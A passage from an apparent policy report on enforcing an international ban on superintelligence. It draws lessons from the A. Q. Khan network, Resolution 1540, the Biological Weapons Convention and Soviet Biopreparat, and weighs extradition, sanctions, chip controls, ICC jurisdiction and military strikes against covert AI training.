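Urs Tinner probably did more to stop Libya's programme by informing than a long prison sentence for him could have done. But other engineers can see that the people who supplied a nuclear weapons programme for years spent little or no time in prison. An AI agency that expects to rely on informants should agree with prosecutors at the start on what it will promise those who inform, and keep separate evidence that it can show in court.

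Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan directly. Many Pakistanis regarded him as a hero, and he received a state funeral when he died in 2021. The threat of prison under another country's laws can hardly deter someone whose own government protects him. We can therefore learn more from the network about the failure to punish than about whether punishment would have worked.

### Making every country pass a law

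The Malaysian factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts had apparently broken no Malaysian law. Its owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, partly in response to gaps in national law like this one.

The resolution binds every UN member. Each state must prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers, from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must prohibit assisting or financing them. States must account for sensitive materials, guard them and control their export. The resolution requires "appropriate" criminal or civil penalties for export violations, but it sets no prison terms and leaves the details to each country.

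By the time of a 2022 review, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once to the committee that oversees the resolution. The FATF's finding that only 16% of assessed countries effectively enforce proliferation-finance sanctions suggests that far fewer have working laws. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

An AI treaty could borrow the requirement that states outlaw private violations, because a covert developer will look for a country without such a law. MIRI's draft binds only countries that join. The Security Council could bind every country, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto the measure.

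### Do chips resemble enriched uranium?

People who want to control AI through chips often compare them to nuclear material.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | About 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium for a first bomb | About 10,000 H100s for a 10^25 FLOP run in three weeks |
| Detectable signature | Large plants, emissions and radioactive particles | Heat and steady power use, mainly above 10 MW |
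| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Almost every industry |
| Capable actors | Nine armed states; no known private bomb | Mostly companies in the United States and China |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the files can copy a model |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes much of the success of nuclear monitoring to the difficulty of getting weapons material and of hiding the plants that make it. The final design and assembly of a bomb can take place in small laboratories, so monitors concentrate on the material. AI research by a small team is equally hard to detect, which is a good reason to monitor the chips it would need to scale up.

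New chips may even be easier to control than uranium. Khan's suppliers could make centrifuge parts in an ordinary engineering factory, but no such factory could make an advanced AI chip, so governments would not have to search ordinary factories for chip production.

Both technologies also let people stay within the law while preparing to break it. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hide a weapons programme, states that sprint openly towards a bomb, and states that "hedge" by building up civilian technology they could later use to make one. Whatever its intentions, every company with a large data centre is in the position of a hedging state.

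The first argument against the comparison is that physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Designers can reduce that amount somewhat, but AI researchers seem to have cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year. A hidden 25 kg of highly enriched uranium would be about as dangerous today as in 1990, whereas ten thousand hidden chips become more dangerous each year as methods improve, at least until they wear out.

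Uranium also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can find microscopic particles years after someone has moved the equipment, and laboratory analysis shows how enriched they are. A chip that has trained an illegal model looks the same as one that has simulated the weather, and if the operator has wiped the logs, physical sampling won't show which it did. Holding highly enriched uranium without permission is suspicious in itself because the material has few civilian uses, whereas AI chips are ordinary business equipment, and companies had already bought millions of them before anyone agreed on rules.

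In this respect a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how their owner arranges them and how long they run. Inspectors accept centrifuges in civilian plants because they can measure how enriched the uranium is when it comes out. The equivalent for AI would be a reliable test of what a model can do, but testing a model is much less precise than measuring enrichment.

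The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a finished model can be copied. Libya had a warhead design but was still years from a bomb because it had no weapons material. Someone who steals a finished model needs no more compute to train it, only enough to run it. For a two-terabyte model, 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each are barely enough to hold it, and somewhat more would run it comfortably. A nuclear-style system could work quite well against large new training runs, particularly if it began before many more chips were sold, and still fail to contain a model that had already escaped.

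It is unclear how much enforcement has limited the number of nuclear-armed states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections and export controls surely helped, but countries such as Germany and Japan also had American protection and little reason to build their own weapons. AI developers expect large profits from more capable models, so an AI ban would have to counter a much stronger incentive.

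Allison and Herzog warn that AI could weaken nuclear enforcement too, by replacing some of the experts a weapons programme needs and helping to conceal the programme. Detection has usually improved in bursts after a crisis, as it did after Iraq, while commercial AI improves continuously. They think detection is still ahead, but their model uses illustrative numbers, so it can't show how long that will last.

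## What does the enforcement of biological weapons prohibitions show?

The history of the treaty banning biological weapons is a better guide to AI research by small teams than nuclear inspections are, because biological weapons research also needs little equipment and leaves few physical traces. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but this doesn't work for bacteria because they multiply. The biological weapons treaty also has no inspectors.

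### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states. They promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. They also give up weapons designed to spread such agents.

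The Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs by purpose and quantity and has no list of banned ones. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but it breaks the rule if it grows far more than the tests could need. Because there is no list, the ban also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972, when the convention opened for signature. But an inspector who found a flask of anthrax would have to work out what it was for to tell whether the laboratory had broken the rule.

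A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. The Council rejected its request for an investigation.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and site visits. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, ended the talks in July 2001 by refusing to support the draft "even with changes". Mahley argued that inspections could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories, yet would have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in a country that cheated. Such a country could hide the work at sites it did not have to declare.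 No other country at the session opposed the draft, although some were still making demands that might have blocked it later.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about export controls on biological materials and technology.

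The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). An agreement by the group would not soon change this, because much of the verification text concerns what later discussions should cover. If an AI treaty left inspections to a later protocol, they could be delayed just as long.

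### Life sentences, seldom used

The convention leaves punishment to national law. Title 18 of the U.S. Code contains several offences of differing seriousness, while Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* has one main offence.

| Law | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Knowingly developing, making or possessing an agent for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or any organisation to do so | Life |
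| 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Knowingly possessing a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 175b | Possessing a listed agent without the required registration | 5 years |
| Biological Weapons Act, section 1 | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping an agent that has no peaceful justification | Life |

The lesser American offences do not require prosecutors to prove that someone wanted a weapon. For example, a man in Vienna, Virginia, who had extracted the poison ricin at home pleaded guilty to possessing it without registration, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

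The British Act is harsh on managers. If a company commits the offence because of a director's negligence, the director is also guilty and faces the same maximum sentence of life in prison. American judges hesitated over jailing the DeCosters, the egg producers, for three months. Apparently no manager has ever gone to prison under the British clause, so nobody knows whether a court would impose a long sentence for negligence. Prosecutors in England and Wales also need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case, which gives scientists some protection from careless charges.

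Britain brought its first charges under the Act about 40 years after Parliament passed it, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Defendant acquitted of attempted murder in ‘Breaking Bad’ plot* (2014). American cases are also rare. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* covers 62,097 people sentenced in fiscal 2025 for whom the Commission knew which guideline the judge had applied. The weapons of mass destruction guideline, which also applies to nuclear and chemical cases, was the main one for five of them.

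| Defendant | Conduct | How the authorities found out | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuntal Patel, UK | Bought the poison abrin online while contemplating suicide or killing her mother | US agents arrested the seller and posed as him | 3 years |
| Pascale Ferrier, US | Posted ricin to President Trump and eight Texas officials | She sent threatening letters with it | 262 months, or almost 22 years |
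| Jason Clampit, US | Made ricin, saying it was for traps against trespassers | An anonymous tip | 8 years |
| Axel Rudakubana, UK | Made ricin at home | Police searched his home after he had murdered three children | 12 years, alongside life sentences |

In *R v Kuntal Patel*, Singh (2014) explained the short sentence partly by the abuse Patel had suffered from her mother. In *R v Axel Rudakubana* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the judge gave a sentence four times as long for a more advanced effort by someone who wanted to kill many people. The U.S. Department of Justice described Ferrier's case in *Foreign National Sentenced to Over 21 Years for Mailing Ricin to President* and also announced Clampit's.

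All four acted alone, with plant poisons. Courts have used these laws to punish people who wanted to kill a relative or a politician, but hardly ever against government scientists, the offenders the convention's drafters had in mind.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a large scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Some of them did, but others worked alongside older military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

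The best early clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The map settled the argument in favor of a leak, 13 years after the outbreak.

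In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that the programme was far larger than Western intelligence had believed and centred on civilian institutes. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. The hosts denied everything and kept some areas closed, but vaccine research could hardly explain the production capacity and the explosion test chamber that the visitors saw. Alibek, who had helped organise the deception, defected to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

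Those visits weaken Mahley's argument somewhat. Inspectors found useful evidence at a cheating country's sites, although a defector had told them where to look. Routine visits might have forced the Soviet Union to give up its large, well-equipped civilian factories and work in smaller places.

The programme also shows how badly the formula for a secret's survival can fail when insiders do not decide independently. If each of 60,000 people had a chance of just one in 100,000 per year of telling a foreign government, the chance of 15 years without a report would be

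(1 − 0.00001)^(60,000 × 15) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 8,000. The staff was smaller at first, but the long silence had other causes. The KGB watched these people, few could travel, and many knew only their own part of the work. Some also believed that the Americans were cheating too. A covert AI project run by a closed state could keep secrets in the same way, even if it employed thousands.

Nobody is known to have gone to prison for the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992 and ordered it to end, but Biopreparat's head kept his job for years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Western governments paid many former weapons scientists to do peaceful research because they feared that unemployed experts would sell their skills to Iran or Iraq. This was probably wiser than demanding trials that Russia would have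 refused to hold, but it left the scientists unpunished for breaking the convention.

### Private groups

Japan banned biological weapons in 1982. In 1990 the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make botulinum toxin, and it later worked on anthrax. It had money, trained scientists and its own buildings. Its biological attacks failed, partly because its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 1993 neighbours in Tokyo complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, but the authorities did not discover the cause. Police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation.

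The group then turned to nerve gas. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, and police raided its buildings two days later. By then the biological work had gone on for about five years. Japan hanged 13 members in 2018, including Seiichi Endo, who had led much of that work. They were convicted of murder, so even in this case the ban on biological weapons played little part in the punishment.

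A smaller group hid its work just as well. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, and about 750 people fell ill. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* notes that most members of the group's own medical corporation did not know about the project. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers. The truth emerged a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his aides.

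### Butler and Kurtz

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI was still looking for whoever had killed five people with anthrax sent through the post in 2001, and it sent dozens of agents. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then said that agents had pressured him into signing it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples and defrauding his university.

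The jury acquitted Butler of lying about the vials and convicted him on 47 counts. Three were for shipping plague bacteria to Tanzania without the right permit, and most of the other 44 concerned payments from drug companies. The judge sentenced him to two years, well below the recommended range, partly because his earlier research had saved lives. Butler did some things wrong, but without the terrorism scare the payments would probably have led only to a dispute with his employer. Other scientists could also see that his trouble began when he reported a problem himself.

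Steven Kurtz, who taught art at the University at Buffalo, had done even less. He used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure, and the emergency workers he had called noticed his laboratory equipment. The FBI searched his house, and prosecutors sought evidence for a case under the biological weapons statute. They instead charged him with mail and wire fraud, because the geneticist Robert Ferrell had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for him through a university account. Kurtz faced up to 20 years in prison. In 2008 a judge dismissed the charges, finding that they did not describe a crime. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a minor offence and paid a $500 fine.

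In both cases, investigators initially feared weapons, and prosecutors turned to fraud charges. Prosecutors in AI cases could do the same. In the two-data-centre example, the company lied to the owners about simulating the weather, and a jury would understand that lie more easily than a compute total. Charging fraud makes guilty people easier to convict, but it also lets prosecutors keep pursuing a researcher after their original suspicion has proved unfounded.

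The effect on lawful research is less clear than scientists feared at the time. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues (2010) studied American publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and authors grew, as expected given a sharp rise in government funding. But each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding, and more authors left the field than left research on a less regulated bacterium. The study measured the new rules and the funding together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the prosecutions. It suggests that researchers will accept strict rules if someone pays for the extra work.

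### He Jiankui

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui deliberately broke Chinese guidelines that forbade the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. He edited the genes of human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. His team forged an ethics approval and hid the nature of the work from some of the medical staff.

Several American scientists knew about the plan or the pregnancy, but none went public. In November 2018 the journalist Antonio Regalado found documents about the trial in a Chinese clinical registry and published the story. He Jiankui had been preparing his own announcement, with videos and an interview, because he expected to be admired. A secret is easy to uncover when its owner wants to reveal it, so an AI researcher who hopes for fame may be caught the same way, though one who wants money or power has less reason to talk.

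In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter terms, one of them suspended. The offence was practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific crime for implanting edited embryos. It created one in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to research on gene editing. No one has publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo since his trial, though worldwide condemnation may explain that better than his prison term does.

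### Is AI research like biology?

In both biology and AI, a few people with ordinary equipment can do dangerous work without most of their colleagues knowing. The same knowledge has good and bad uses, and anyone can copy a paper or a file. If these similarities were all that mattered, AI restrictions would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and governments would have to depend on defectors, tips and luck to find violations.

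Under biological weapons law, whether someone may keep germs depends mostly on what they want them for. A ban on superintelligence could not work that way. Almost everyone who builds advanced AI hopes to cure diseases or make money, which are both peaceful purposes, so a purpose test would let nearly every developer go free. People who favour a ban think the system would be dangerous whatever its makers intended. The rule that He Jiankui broke is a closer model because it forbade the act even when a scientist meant to help. But such a rule can't use good intentions to separate harmless researchers from dangerous ones, so it has to describe the forbidden act much more precisely than the biological convention does.

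Training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count, whereas a team can grow bacteria in a shed. Mahley's claim that inspectors would find nothing useful is therefore much weaker for large training runs than it was for biological weapons. It remains strong for inventing new training methods, at least until a team needs to test them at scale.

AI is harder to police in other respects. Investigators could map the patients made ill by the Sverdlovsk leak, whereas a successful training run harms nobody nearby. Many armed forces were willing to give up biological weapons because they doubted the weapons' value in battle, and the United States renounced its own in 1969, before the convention existed. Companies and governments, by contrast, expect a great deal from more capable AI.

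Copying others' work is also less useful in biology than in AI. Aum's scientists could read the published literature and still failed, because growing and spreading a pathogen takes practical skill that papers don't convey. Someone who steals a trained AI model needs chips to run it, but doesn't need comparable skill.

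## What can be done when violators are abroad or protected by a state?

A government can punish people only if it can reach them or something they own. If it bans advanced AI training within its borders, the work may continue elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Those estimates reflect how far behind the rivals were, so they could be too long if researchers from the leading laboratories took their knowledge abroad.

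### A researcher gets on a plane

Suppose the United States has enacted a ban like S. 5493, and the research lead from the two-data-centre example flies to a country with no such law. American prosecutors want to try him for the illegal run.

Extradition treaties usually require *dual criminality*, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. If a developer carries out an illegal training run and moves to a country that allows training at any scale, its courts would probably refuse to extradite him for the run. In 2008 Britain's highest court blocked the extradition of Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the engineering firm Morgan Crucible, on American price-fixing charges, because price-fixing was not in itself a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. But Britain extradited him in 2010 on related charges, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison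 for conspiring to obstruct justice.

Prosecutors could try something similar with the research lead if he helped to deceive the data centres' owners by saying the company was simulating the weather, since fraud is a crime almost everywhere. But under the rule of *specialty*, a country that receives a suspect can normally try him only for the offences in the extradition order, so the research lead might go to prison for fraud and never face the 20-year charge.

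A violator might start a second training run abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the ban would have to explicitly cover conduct overseas. Congress can do this for US citizens, but it would have a much weaker claim over a foreign researcher who used to work in California and has gone home.

The authorities would also have to arrest the violator. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, gave a talk in North Korea on cryptocurrency in 2019. US agents arrested him that November at Los Angeles airport, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison for conspiring to violate sanctions law. If he had stayed away from the United States and its extradition partners, he might have avoided arrest.

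A law can affect citizens abroad without any arrests if their employers care about obeying it. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

### When a state protects the suspect

China does not extradite its own citizens and has no extradition treaty with the United States. It has also put pressure on a country that arrested one of its citizens. In December 2018 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver because American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. A Canadian judge ruled that the case met the dual criminality test because the alleged conduct would also be fraud in Canada. But Meng was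 never extradited. In September 2021 she reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home, and China released both Canadians.

A state that sponsors an AI project would have even more reason to protect its researchers, as Pakistan protected A. Q. Khan. Smaller countries might then hesitate to arrest the researchers.

When no state is protecting a suspect, a treaty could help by requiring every member to prosecute or extradite them. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking works this way, and nearly every country has joined it. Members of an AI treaty would also have to define the offence in similar terms, or dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries, could still block extradition.

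### Sanctions on people and companies

A government can freeze a person's assets and refuse them a visa without a trial. The most detailed evidence on such measures comes from Thomas Biersteker and colleagues, who studied UN targeted sanctions from 1991 onwards, including asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and limits on particular goods. They divided the sanctions into about 60 episodes and judged each one separately against three aims. By their assessment, the sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of episodes, limited what the target could do in 28%, and sent an effective signal of disapproval in 27%.

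Even these modest figures may overstate how well sanctions work, because nearly every episode also involved negotiations, and many involved peacekeepers or force. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. One well-known dataset of economic sanctions in general lists 40 of 115 cases as successes. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five. But such studies miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough.

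For AI, the 28% rate at which sanctions constrained their targets matters more than the 10% rate at which they changed the targets' behavior. An asset freeze probably won't persuade a researcher who believes in the project to stop, but it may prevent the project from paying suppliers. Many targets in the UN study were armed groups and governments fighting for survival. A company that needs foreign customers should be easier to influence, as the American ban on supplying ZTE showed.

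Huawei proved harder to stop. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019 and later cut off its supply of advanced chips. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021 but had nearly returned to its peak by 2024. By then the company was selling phones and AI processors with chips made in China. The restrictions reduced Huawei's sales for several years, but they also gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

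States can also order companies to ignore foreign sanctions. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Beijing did so after the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. A bank with business in both countries then has to break one government's rules or the other's.

### Chips are harder to move than people

A research lead who moves abroad can take his knowledge of a training method with him but not 10,000 H100 chips, so denying chips to his new country may be more effective than pursuing him. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that only members of the draft treaty be allowed to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would also give countries a reason to join, since members could keep running today's models.

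Current American policy is much looser. By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended limits on rare earth exports, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new restrictions also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese organisations rent computing power. This closes a gap, because a project that can use chips over the internet doesn't need to import them.

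Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few as China tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Withholding chips becomes less effective as that gap closes. It is also less credible as a penalty for dangerous research if governments lift it in exchange for minerals.

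### A crime against humanity?

Under *universal jurisdiction*, a country can try someone for certain very serious crimes even if neither the crime nor the people involved had any connection to it. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity in Damascus. Germany could try him because he had moved there. A country could claim universal jurisdiction over people who build superintelligence, but others would probably object, since international law recognises such jurisdiction for only a few crimes, such as piracy, genocide and torture.

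MIRI's treaty notes suggest treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, limits that term to acts such as murder and enslavement that form part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians. A training run is not an attack in this sense, so the statute would need an amendment.

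Any member of the International Criminal Court can propose an amendment to its treaty. If the members can't reach a consensus, two thirds of them must vote for it, which means more than 80 of about 125. An amendment that changes the list of crimes binds only the members that separately accept it. If a member refused, the Court could not try its citizens for the new crime, or anyone who committed that crime on its territory. Members added the crime of aggression in 2010, but the Court gained jurisdiction over it only eight years later, and fewer than half of the members have accepted the change.

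The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not members of the International Criminal Court. An American could still face charges for work done in a member country, such as Britain, if that country had accepted the amendment. The UN Security Council can refer cases from non-members to the Court, but the United States and China could each veto a referral.

The Court also has no police. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. But Mongolia, a member, welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the Court's warrant for his arrest. The United States has imposed sanctions on several of the Court's judges.

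The wording would be another problem, because the note in *Article IX* refers to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Hardly any researcher thinks of their work that way, so if prosecutors had to prove such an intention, they could convict almost nobody. Without that requirement, the offence would put a well-meaning engineer in the same category as a torturer. An ordinary treaty crime with a duty to prosecute or extradite seems more useful. The proposal would be useful mainly for expressing condemnation, which would be convincing only once most countries agreed that the work was wrong.

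### From sanctions to air strikes

When a government is itself responsible for a violation, the draft treaty provides for pressure on that state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that members would not have to enforce the ban against countries outside the treaty, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

*Article XII* of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes what those measures could be. A member may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", but only as a last resort, and should normally try milder steps first. The table lists the draft's measures roughly in order of severity, with the possible consequences of a mistake.

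| Measure | Cost if the suspicion was wrong |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, or an appeal to the UN Security Council | Damaged relations |
| Trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Lost income, though governments can lift the measures |
| Cyber operations to sabotage AI development | Broken equipment, and perhaps damage to unrelated computers |
| Seizing chip clusters | Possible deaths and retaliation, though the chips can be returned |
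| Military action to disable or destroy AI hardware | Deaths and possibly war |

MIRI goes this far mainly because it believes superintelligence built in any country would threaten people in all of them, so no country could opt out of the ban without endangering the others. Scher and colleagues also compare the plan with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

Letting countries keep their AI chips under supervision also makes the draft treaty more dependent on the threat of force. The draft allows this so that people can go on using existing models, and it makes the treaty easier to join. But Scher and colleagues concede that a country that decided to break the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the chip factories, it might need a decade or more.

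The draft weakens its promise to try milder steps first by making an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Sanctions usually take months or years to work, while a large cluster can finish a training run in weeks. Almost any open violation by a major AI power would therefore qualify for the exception.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the head of ControlAI proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that try to build superintelligence, all well short of air strikes.

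### War, mistakes and unlawful force

A commenter on a forum copy of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that no existing treaty authorises force against a country that has not joined it, except in defence against an attack. The UN Charter does allow the Security Council to authorise force, subject to a veto. Countries that join the draft treaty might consent in advance to its enforcement measures, but those that stay out have not consented to them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

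The country under attack might also have nuclear weapons. If a strike on a data centre carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, a leader who thinks the project has a 50% chance of killing everyone may well order it, but one who puts that chance at 0.1% would consider the order insane. So would the government being attacked, which might conclude that its rivals only wanted to keep it weak. Most of the disagreement about using force is about how dangerous superintelligence is.

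A missile strike requires stronger evidence than an inspection does. In the earlier screening example, 4 of the 12 buildings that failed both checks had no violation. In August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain a chemical used to make nerve gas. The US government never produced convincing public proof that the factory had made chemical weapons.

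Force and sabotage have a mixed record even against nuclear programmes. Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But Iraq began its secret enrichment effort after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of 2025. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them, and the worm also infected tens of thousands of other computers. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of an AI model stored elsewhere.

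### Would rivals agree?

All these measures would work better if the United States and China applied them together. Optimists think both countries have a selfish reason to do so. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everyone else. This argument is persuasive only to a government that expects to lose control of the system, because one that expects to keep control will see an enormous prize. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

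The two governments have begun talks, but the talks cover much less than a ban. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

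The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a "super intelligence dialogue" is not a negotiation about banning superintelligence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the meeting, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he also called keeping the American lead the best defence against dangerous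 Chinese models.

None of the announced measures limits training, allows inspections or sets a penalty. But they resemble the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which starts with transparency and confidence-building because the political will for a full agreement is missing. The incident channel could also help directly with enforcement. If American intelligence spotted a suspicious data centre in China, officials could use the channel to ask about it before anyone considered sabotage, provided both sides agreed to treat a suspected covert project as an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
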